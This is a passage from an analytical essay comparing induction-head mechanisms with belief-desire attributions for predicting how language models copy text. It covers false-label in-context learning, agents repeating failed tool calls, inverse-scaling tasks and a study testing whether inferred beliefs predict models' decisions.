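The researchers fitted each head's α and β to the human answers on one passage. They chose this formula because human memory fades in roughly the same way. If α is 0.373 and β is 0, the previous token gains 0.373 points and a token 64 places back gains about 0.006.

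On the four passages not used for fitting, changing the sixth layer raised the model's correlation with people on later presentations by about 0.2 and lowered it on the first presentation by only 0.03. But it also raised the model's perplexity on ordinary stories by more than 40 percent, which is an increase in average loss of at least 0.34 nats. Changing the ninth layer instead gave a better compromise, with a loss increase of about 0.14 nats. GPT-2's unusual recall therefore seems to help it predict ordinary text too. However, the experiment does not tie this recall to induction heads specifically, because changing any layer made the model somewhat more like people, even the early layers that have no induction heads.

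The participants had good reasons to copy, since they expected repetition and could earn money by predicting well. Someone who forecast GPT-2's behavior by imagining a motivated person in its place would correctly expect it to improve with each presentation, but would badly underestimate how much and be wrong about which words remained difficult. They could instead imagine a person with a perfect memory for the text, but that correction comes from knowing that attention can reach earlier tokens directly, not from anything about people. The comparison to a person with perfect memory also fails over long distances, where the ordinary models that Godey and Artzi tested could no longer copy random sequences.

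The problem extends beyond repeated passages. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) reviews studies that use language models to predict how long people take to read each word. At first, models that predicted text better also predicted reading times better, but since about 2022 the relationship has reversed. Oh and Linzen attribute this partly to models' near-perfect access to earlier words and partly to how much models retain from training. For example, a large model can complete "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" with "Tupelo", which many readers could not do. Imagining a person in the model's place may therefore become a less reliable way to predict what models do as they improve, even when the person and the model are predicting the same word.

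### Copying false labels

*Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) tested what happens when copying produces wrong answers. Models received up to 40 worked examples before each question, drawn from 14 text-classification datasets with tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. In one condition, all the labels in the examples were correct. In the other, the labels were consistently swapped, so every positive review was labelled "Negative" and every negative one "Positive".

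GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, was right 65.5 percent of the time after correct examples and 37.4 percent after false ones. Both figures are adjusted for any general preference the model has for certain labels. On tasks with more than two labels, the model's errors after false examples were not random, so confusion alone doesn't explain them. After 40 false examples, it chose the wrong label that the examples had paired with the input's class about twice as often as with no examples.

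Halawi and colleagues also read off the model's provisional answer after each layer. The answers given correct and false examples were similar until about the 13th layer, then diverged sharply. The table shows GPT-J's average accuracy when they switched off parts of the model after layer 16.

| Parts switched off after layer 16 | Accuracy after false examples (%) | Accuracy after correct examples (%) |
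|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4 | 65.5 |
| Feed-forward parts | 38.0 | 65.8 |
| Attention heads | 47.6 | 64.5 |
| Both | 47.7 | 64.0 |

Most of the avoidable loss of accuracy came from late attention heads. To find them, the researchers used a toy task with false labels, such as "sport" for vegetables. They looked for heads that, on reading "beet", attended to the labels of earlier vegetables. The five heads with the strongest attention of this kind raised the false label's logit by 6.5 more than the true label's. Removing these five heads, about 1 percent of the total, closed 38.9 percent of the accuracy gap on average across the 14 datasets. It had little effect on accuracy after correct examples. Removing five random heads instead barely reduced the gap.

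These heads follow the looser rule that Olsson and colleagues proposed, in which the earlier item only needs to resemble the current one. A head following the literal rule would match only the token just before a label. That token, such as a colon, is usually the same in every example, so the head would attend to all the labels alike. It would favor labels over other words, but it would not single out the false label for this particular class. Removing the five heads left more than half of the gap, so other components probably contribute.

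### Are false examples evidence?

Forty consistently wrong labels are good evidence that the next label will be wrong too. On this view, GPT-J's copying serves a goal, because following the labels helps predict the text, even though ignoring them would be better for classifying the review.

Two later results support this view. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes a language model's response to examples as belief updating. On a task with swapped labels, its predictions of how often the model would follow the swap correlated at 0.96 with the results on data left out of the fit. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) compares models of four sizes and finds that larger ones follow swapped labels more, the opposite of what we would expect if following false examples were a crude habit that better models outgrow. The smallest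 model had almost no preference between the swapped label and the ordinary one, while a model with 8 billion parameters favored the swapped label by 1.05 nats, making it nearly three times as likely.

Halawi and colleagues tested whether the model simply learns new names for the classes. They replaced "Positive" and "Negative" in the film-review task with "A" and "B", which have no meaning for false examples to contradict. With the original labels, the model's provisional answers in the middle layers were right more often than chance, even after false examples, but with "A" and "B" they were not. So the meaning of the labels matters, and the middle layers contain information about the true answer that the final output contradicts. This doesn't defeat the objection, because a person who knew that a review was positive but expected the text to call it negative would also have both pieces of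 information.

Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, argues more directly against the evidence account. Six base models labeled short descriptions, such as "barks, fetches sticks", as "dog" or "cat". When all eight examples had the label "cat", accuracy on descriptions of dogs was at most 12 percent, compared with 51 to 86 percent when the labels were balanced. Liu then drew the labels from five nonsense words, including "foo" and "vex". In the four models tested this way, the nonsense words together received 42 to 67 percent of the probability, and "dog" received less than 0.2 percent. Liu reasons that such labels are uninformative, so a model that weighed evidence should have gone back to "dog". This argument is unconvincing because someone who has just read eight nonsense labels has good reason to expect a ninth.

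Another of Liu's results is harder to explain as a response to evidence. Replacing the last of the eight misleading examples with a corrective one raised accuracy from 0 to 100 percent, but replacing the first had no effect. Recent examples may reasonably count for more, but it is odd for an early one to have no effect at all. A mechanism that mostly copies from the latest examples would produce this pattern.

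Tests with false labels therefore show that these models do not reliably aim at correct answers, but the models may still be making sensible predictions about a text full of errors. A more decisive test would make copying a poor way both to answer correctly and to predict the text.

### Correct answers that happen to repeat

In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) used examples that were all correct but happened to have the same answer. In one test, the answer to every example algebra problem was 83, and the next problem was −25 = −41 + a, whose answer is 16. Someone who could do the arithmetic would have little reason to predict 83, since every example fits the usual expectation that a list of solved problems gives correct answers.

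The researchers tested saved versions of two open base models, OLMo3-7B and OLMo3-32B, from throughout training. The smaller model strongly tended to continue the pattern. When it had to count letters after four examples with the same answer, its accuracy stayed near zero throughout training. The larger model solved the problems more often but sometimes went back to continuing the pattern.

The larger model's most abrupt change came in a related test. The answers to 32 sums ran 1, 2, 3 and so on, but the answer to the next sum broke the series. Accuracy was 81 percent after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, zero after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7 percent after 2.21 trillion. Continuing a series is not literal copying, since the next number has not yet appeared as an answer. But the result shows that a model can follow a misleading pattern even when it is able to solve the problem. Accuracy on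 standard tests remained stable throughout, so the model had not become worse at everything. Wen and colleagues suggest that pattern-following circuits compete with circuits that do the task, and that recent training data affects which ones determine the answer. They did not identify the heads involved. No one could have predicted when accuracy would collapse from either the induction rule or a description of the model's goals.

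### Post-trained models and failed actions

There seems to be no published test of what an assistant does when a user gives no instructions and pastes in a random string that starts to repeat. Bajaj and colleagues tested post-trained models on raw text, without the formatting that marks a conversation. Liu's experiment suggests that this formatting matters. With raw text, two post-trained models were 52 to 87 percentage points less accurate when all the examples had the same misleading label than when the examples were balanced. With conversational formatting, the gap shrank to 18 points in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and reversed in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which did better with the one-sided examples. Two models are too few to show what assistants generally do.

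More telling evidence comes from models that act as agents, calling software tools to complete a task. When a call fails, the surrounding program usually adds both the call and the error message to the text and has the model continue. Repeating the same call works against the aim of the task, and the error message is a reason to try something else. Yet Gumaan (2026) found in *Feedback That Backfires* that recording a failure made all six models tested more likely to repeat the call. The models were post-trained and small, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters.

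Gumaan compared the probabilities of four possible calls: the one that failed, the correct one and two other wrong ones. On average, the failed call's share rose from 6 percent before the failure to 54 percent after it. With greedy decoding, the models would have repeated the failed call token for token in 19 percent of cases, compared with none before.

To separate the effect of the call from that of the error message, Gumaan replaced the message with a neutral acknowledgment that did not reveal whether the call had worked. The call's presence alone accounted for 83 percent of the increase in its log probability. Explicitly telling the model not to repeat failed calls did not help. Replacing the call with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76 percent of the effect, although the model could still see from the description that the attempt had failed.

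This is expected if models copied the call because its tokens were in the text. But Gumaan did not remove any attention heads, so the experiment doesn't show that induction heads were responsible. Gumaan also constructed the failed calls rather than using the models' own mistakes. Within each model family, larger models copied less. All the models had fewer than 2 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence of how often leading models repeat failed calls.

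### Instructions to break a pattern or preserve a mistake

The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest, collected tasks on which larger language models did worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winning tasks. In one of them, Pattern Match Suppression, the instruction conflicts directly with copying. A typical prompt contains an instruction to generate six symbols that alternate between A and B "but ending unexpectedly", followed by *A, B, A, B, A,*. The correct next symbol is another A.

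The current token is a comma, which both letters have followed equally often, so a head that matches one token gives them equal weight. A head that matches two tokens gives more weight to B, because B has followed "A," both times. Most of the larger models chose B, the wrong answer, every time, although random guessing would have been right half the time. Among the larger models, only GPT-4 and a post-trained series of GPT-3 models ever chose A. The smallest models in most series got some answers right, perhaps because they were worse at picking up the pattern. People agreed with the intended answer on every example checked, although the word "unexpectedly" is somewhat vague.

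Resisting Correction, another winning task, tests the reverse problem by asking models to repeat exactly a sentence that contains a small mistake, such as "prios" for "priors". An induction head helps here, because "prios" followed the same words in the original sentence. Small models usually copied the mistake as instructed, while larger ones corrected it more often. In two model series, post-training to follow instructions made this trend worse.

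The larger models copied when told to break a pattern and failed to copy when told to preserve a mistake. In both cases, they chose the continuation more common in ordinary text. Neither a general tendency to copy nor a tendency to follow instructions would produce both errors. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that in Resisting Correction, larger models' knowledge of typical sentences outweighed the instruction. That knowledge must also have outweighed whatever their induction heads contributed.

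These results are now mostly of historical interest. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that performance recovered in large enough models on six of the 11 tasks. With one worked example in the prompt, performance did not decline steadily with size on any task. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tests three reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini, on nine of the tasks. All three improved on Resisting Correction when they reasoned for longer, and Claude Sonnet 4 also improved on Pattern Match Suppression. Most of the models were nearly perfect on a task in which many algebra problems had the same answer. Reasoning may help because a model can write down the right answer before committing to it, and then copy it.

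Newer models still sometimes correct text they should reproduce. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) tested models that read text from images of documents containing deliberate errors. For scrambled words, explicitly telling the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL not to correct anything cut its additional transcription errors from 2.04 to 1.07 percent of words. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) found that even advanced models, including a reasoning version of Claude 4 Opus, fail some simple instructions that go against their training habits. No one seems to have published results for the leading models of late 2026 on the original contest tasks.

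## Would attributing beliefs and desires predict the same copying?

People usually describe an AI assistant by what it knows and what it is trying to do, and these descriptions often predict its answers well. In *What are large language models doing?*, the philosopher Keith Frankish (2024) asked ChatGPT 3.5 where the novelist Balzac was married. It answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. Frankish then asked whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, where the bride was, and where a reader named Sally should go to see the town where her favorite author married. All the answers fit a single belief, that Balzac was married in Berdychiv. Induction heads could help the model spell "Berdychiv" again, but the induction rule doesn't predict that the model will answer a question about Sally's travels with that name.

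With random tokens, the circuit seems to have the advantage:

1. Someone who knows the induction circuit can predict that a model will continue an arbitrary sequence word for word once its beginning has reappeared nearby.
2. Models do this.
3. The goals people ordinarily attribute to a model, such as helping, informing or telling the truth, don't predict it.
4. So the mechanism predicts some behavior that the ordinary belief-desire account misses.

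This argument is a reconstruction, as no one seems to have published it in this form, but much of the material comes from Millière and Buckner. A previous-token head writes to one part of the vector, and they compare that part to a variable in a computer program, which works the same way whatever value it holds. That is why the circuit can predict copying where no goal calls for it. But they use the example to show that models do more than recall familiar word pairs, not to argue against attributing beliefs to them.

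Most of the evidence for copying comes from base models or from raw text, which weakens the argument. Few people would say that a base model wants to help. Shanahan distinguishes the bare model, which only predicts sequences, from the dialogue system built around it, and argues that talk of beliefs about the world can make sense only for the whole system. The ordinary attributions of beliefs and desires fit an assistant in conversation, but whether an assistant in that setting copies unexplained random strings remains untested.

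### A desire to predict the text

The best reply to the argument is to attribute a different goal to the model. If the model wants to predict the text and believes that the text is repeating, it should copy. Under the intentional stance, we should attribute that belief to it, since a rational agent with both copies in view ought to notice the repetition.

Frankish considers attributing a desire to predict the next word. To predict the answers about Balzac from that desire, we would also have to attribute very detailed beliefs about word sequences. He thinks this would have no real advantage over the design stance because it would amount to much the same thing. He prefers to attribute a desire to play what he calls the chat game, in which the player receives text from an unknown source and has to respond as a cooperative speaker would, with answers that are informative, true, relevant and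 clear.

If we assume the model believes that a text is repeating, we can predict each of the next 128 tokens from that belief and the text itself. Dennett's warning that the intentional stance can't predict exact words therefore doesn't apply to copying.

The reply also predicts something that the simplest circuit gets wrong. A rational predictor would update its belief by the usual rule:

odds of a repeat after a match = odds before × (chance of the match if the text is repeating / chance of the match by coincidence)

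Suppose the text so far has 128 different random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, and the predictor starts with odds of one in 10,000 that a repeat is beginning. A new random token matches one of them by chance about 0.26 percent of the time, so one match multiplies the odds by about 390, which makes a repeat about 4 percent likely. If the next token also continues the earlier sequence, the odds rise by another factor of 50,000, to about 1,950 to one. A rational predictor should therefore hardly copy after one match and copy with near certainty after two, whereas a head that matches a single token would promote copying equally in both cases.

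Trained models are closer to the rational predictor here. Bajaj and colleagues found only a weak preference for copying after one repeated word, and the transformer that Jelassi and colleagues trained on random letters matched about five letters. Heads that match several tokens would also explain these results, but someone who knew only the textbook circuit would have predicted them less accurately than someone who assumed the model was a rational predictor.

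### Prediction or redescription?

The desire to predict text is based directly on the training objective. Training lowers a model's loss, so an ideally trained model would give a high probability to whatever comes next. Saying that the model wants to do this adds no information about training.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) compares a goal of reducing training loss to the idea that every animal's goal is to maximize its inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the spread of its genes through itself and its relatives. Any animal can be described this way, but knowing that a particular animal is hungry or frightened is more useful for predicting what it will do next. The induction circuit is closer to hunger, because training produced it and it now affects the model's behavior.

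In the HAPAX experiment, Şahin and colleagues left predictable repeats out of the training loss, and the model lost most of its ability to copy random tokens. Someone could have predicted this result from the training procedure without mentioning a desire. They would also need to know the procedure to say that this model wanted to predict only the other tokens.

Still, the reply makes a claim that can be wrong. A predictor that can do algebra should not expect the next answer to be 83 just because the previous answers were. Yet the larger model that Wen and colleagues tested sometimes continued such patterns even though it could solve the problems.

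A defender can explain these failures by adding that the model believed the pattern would continue. But if we can add beliefs this way, we may be able to find one that fits any output. Smith and colleagues describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which any two help to predict the third. When we infer both the belief and the desire from the same action, many combinations fit equally well. The text-predictor reply avoids this problem only if we specify the desire and the belief before seeing what the model does.

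Even then, the goal is too general to explain most of the details. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) argues that knowing a model predicts tokens doesn't explain why a different pattern in model outputs has its particular shape or why three models differ on it. Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, grants that developers train models on next-token prediction but likewise argues that reducing models to that task leaves too much out. An explanation of copying needs to cover which repeated sequences a model can continue and where it goes wrong.

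### Five cases compared

The table compares the literal induction rule with two attributions: that the model is an assistant that wants to help the user, and that it wants to predict the text.

| Case | What models do | Induction circuit | Assistant | Text predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random block begins to repeat | Usually copy it if the first copy is close | Copies | No clear prediction | Copies |
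| A user asks for a copy of a string full of repeated substrings | Sometimes lose their place or fail to stop | Loses its place or fails to stop | Copies exactly | Copies exactly |
| A model has one layer of attention | Does not learn to copy random tokens | Does not copy | Same as a deeper model | Copies |
| Training loss drops | Early, at a point that depends on the training settings | Drops when the circuit forms, at no stated time | No prediction | No prediction |
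| A list reads "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" | Capable models write "Cairo" | "Athens" or "Beijing" | "Cairo" | "Cairo" |

For the random repeat, the circuit and the text-predictor attribution give the same prediction when the two copies are close together. Over longer distances, the text-predictor attribution is less accurate, because a rational agent with the whole text in view would still copy, but the ordinary models that Godey and Artzi tested could not. The circuit may explain this failure, because longer texts dilute a head's attention. The assistant attribution gives no clear prediction because a helpful assistant might continue the string, ask what it means or point out that the user seems to have pasted something twice.

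A request to copy gives both the assistant and the text predictor a reason to produce an exact copy, whatever the string contains. If we added that the model has a poor memory or can't count, as we might for a person, we would expect trouble with 300 identical letters, but not the threshold at five repeated letters that Jelassi and colleagues found. Matching on a fixed number of tokens does predict that threshold, but the circuit doesn't predict Qwen3.5's early stops and empty replies.

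The one-layer model is the hardest case for the text-predictor attribution. Developers can train one-layer and two-layer models on the same text with the same loss, so there is no basis for attributing different desires to them. One could say that the one-layer model never notices the repetition, but the reason to expect that comes from the circuit. The smeared-key experiment makes the problem worse, because it took a one-layer model through the phase change without altering the text or the training objective. The assistant attribution fails in the same way, although few people would apply it to such a small base model.

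None of the three accounts predicts when the loss will drop, but the circuit ties the drop to the formation of induction heads and to particular tokens. The two attributions explain less. If the model has a desire to predict text from the start, that desire gives no reason for the loss to plateau and then suddenly drop, and a desire to help has no clear connection to training loss.

The circuit gives the wrong answer on the list of capitals. The current token is a colon, and the tokens that followed earlier colons were "Athens" and "Beijing", so a literal induction head would favor those. If we treat the model as an assistant that believes the user wants capitals, or as a text predictor that believes the list pairs each country with its capital, we would predict "Cairo", provided the model has learned Egypt's capital.

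The circuit does best overall mainly because four of the five cases concern copying. If the cases had all been questions about Balzac, the assistant would have done best.

### How well must an attribution predict?

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) discusses interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if these explain its behavior well, on the assumption that it is rational. An explanation is good if it is simple enough and makes accurate predictions across a wide range of hypothetical situations. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground is about as simple as appealing to gravity, but it makes worse predictions when the situation changes. A desire for coffee explains why someone buys a cup far more simply than cell biology would, with little loss of accuracy.

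By this standard, saying that the model "believes that the text is repeating" is more like attributing a desire to the apple than to the customer. This explanation is about as simple as the induction rule, and its predictions fail when someone removes a layer or plants a repeated substring. But interpretationists judge a system by its behavior as a whole, so one poor explanation would not show that a model has no beliefs.

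Lederman and Mahowald's evidence comes from a task that copying can't solve. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and state true facts about them. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who took part in the French Revolution and whose life matched Robespierre's. An induction head could help write "Starlight" after "Marion" the second time, but it could not ensure that the facts were true of Robespierre. Attributing to GPT-4 an intention to use the name for Robespierre would predict this, as well as its answers to further questions. Lederman and Mahowald offer this as an illustration and say that more work would be needed to show how reliably models do it. They also point out that attributing beliefs to people would still be useful even if physics could in principle predict everything they do, so finding a circuit does not show that attributing beliefs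 to a model is useless.

Dennett treated the choice of stance as a practical one. Someone playing against a chess computer does best to ask what a good move would be, but redesigning the computer requires knowing how its program works. Frankish emphasizes Dennett's rule that we should take the intentional stance only when it gives us predictive power we can't feasibly get another way. A researcher who knows the circuit can predict copying without the intentional stance, and needs the circuit to predict the effect of removing a head. A user who has never heard of induction heads will more easily get the right answer about a repeated random sequence by imagining what a good predictor would do.

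The same rule limits how much content we should attribute to a belief. Dennett allowed that a thermostat might have beliefs of a sort, but not beliefs about rooms or temperatures, because it can't tell these apart from other things. A head that matches one token responds the same way to a repeated passage and to a single word that happens to recur. Even if we take the intentional stance toward the head, its behavior doesn't justify attributing a belief as rich as "the text is repeating."

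Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes a further condition, that attributing a desire should unite behaviors that no single mechanism explains. An animal may look for food in many ways, in response to different things it senses, and these may share no physiological feature that sets them apart from its other behavior. Grouping them by the goal of finding food allows predictions that would otherwise be impossible. A thermostat does everything through one mechanism, so attributing a desire to it unites nothing. Copying random tokens is close to the thermostat's case, since one kind of circuit accounts for much of it. The answers about Balzac are closer to the animal's search for food, at least until somebody finds a single mechanism behind them.

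Other philosophers hold that beliefs are internal states, so for them a circuit can be evidence for a belief as well as an alternative to attributing one. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have a mind?*, use interpretability research to argue that language models have internal representations. The induction circuit could be an example, since it stores and uses the identity of earlier tokens. However, neither of its heads represents the fact that the text is repeating. So on this view the circuit is some evidence that the model represents individual tokens, but no evidence for the belief attributed in the text-predictor reply.

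Shanahan accepts belief talk as shorthand, as when someone says that a watch doesn't realize the clocks have changed. The risk is that people will take it literally because language models behave so much like people. Shanahan allows that a model might "know" which words tend to follow others, such as "little" after "Twinkle, twinkle", but insists that this differs from knowing facts about the world. Copying random tokens requires only the first kind of knowledge. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, an online essay, calls the intentional stance the best available tool for explaining what language models do, but the circuit is a better tool for explaining copying.

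### A test of beliefs in capable models

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested directly whether beliefs predict what models do. They asked nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, to decide whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

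Each area had 500 cases, and each case came with 16 prompts. In three prompts the model had to judge how likely something was, and in the other 13 it had to make a yes-or-no decision. Many of the decisions were the same choice in different words. For example, in one prompt the rule was to screen a patient if the probability of disease was at least 20 percent. Another prompt described a bet that gained four points if the patient had the disease and lost one point otherwise. In a third, a missed case was four times as bad as a false alarm. A rational agent that put the probability at 30 percent and cared only about average results would say yes to all three.

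Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single number z, between 0 and 1, represented the model's degree of belief in each case. The probability p of a yes then follows from

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × log(z / (1 − z))

They fitted a and b separately for each decision and required b to be positive, so that a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. For example, if a is 5.55 and b is 4, the probability of a yes is about 4 percent when z is 10 percent, 50 percent when z is 20 percent, and about 90 percent when z is 30 percent.

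Smolin and Wilder inferred z from a model's probability estimates and used it to predict the model's decisions in new cases. They also inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the estimates. They measured success partly by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, where chance is 0.5. Highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the inferred belief explained 60 to 90 percent of the variation in their answers. Less capable models scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number did not noticeably improve the predictions. For the most capable models, predictions remained accurate in an area and a wording that Smolin and Wilder had left out of the fit.

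This is good evidence that attributing beliefs to capable models can help predict what they do. The intentional stance assumes a rational agent rather than one with human limitations, so this also fits Oh and Linzen's finding that better models have become worse stand-ins for human readers.

The result doesn't carry over directly to copying. Many of the prompts gave the model a goal, through a threshold, a bet or a cost, which left mainly its belief to infer. A random string specifies no goal. Smolin and Wilder also inferred each belief from the model's other answers, whereas the text-predictor reply is based on what the model ought to believe given the text in front of it. Their result therefore shows that a capable model's answers are consistent with one another, at least in one-off decisions. They leave other kinds of task to future work.

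Their method could also test the text-predictor reply. One could ask a model how likely a text is to be repeating, offer it bets on the next token, and infer a degree of belief from its answers. If the reply is right, this degree of belief should predict how much probability the model gives to the copied token when it simply continues the text. Nobody seems to have tried this. The questions would change the prompt, which could affect the result. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times before estimating a probability, about half of the variation in the estimates came from which piece of reasoning the model had written.

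### Habits and priming in people

People also do things that their goals don't explain. Someone who has just moved may drive to their old address, or repeat a phrase they just heard without meaning to. We don't conclude from this that people have no beliefs or desires, so it would be unfair to conclude that a model has none because it copies.

Millière and Buckner note that psychologists often blame human errors on limited memory or attention rather than a lack of competence, and that similar limits may explain some errors by language models. But they warn that such excuses need independent evidence, since without it one could use them to protect any theory from failure. To say that a model merely acted out of habit, we should be able to show that its behavior follows a cue and not its reasons for acting.

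Smith and colleagues describe how to do this with a dog that whines at the door when it doesn't need to go out. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining leads to the garden. If it keeps whining when the owner is plainly skeptical, the whining is more likely to be a learned response.

Gumaan's experiment with failed tool calls is similar. Telling the models not to repeat a failed call gave them a reason to stop, but it didn't reduce the repetition. They were responding mainly to the tokens of the failed call.

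The comparison with habits is therefore a good defense of attributing beliefs to models in general. But anyone who uses it has to accept that the ordinary belief-desire account misses some copying, because predicting a habit requires knowing what triggers it. The defense also works better for people than for models, because we know roughly what people and other animals want and can usually tell which of their actions are lapses. Smith and colleagues point out that researchers still disagree about what drives, if any, a language model has. Without knowing that, it is hard to say whether a model that copies is failing to pursue its goal or doing what it wants.
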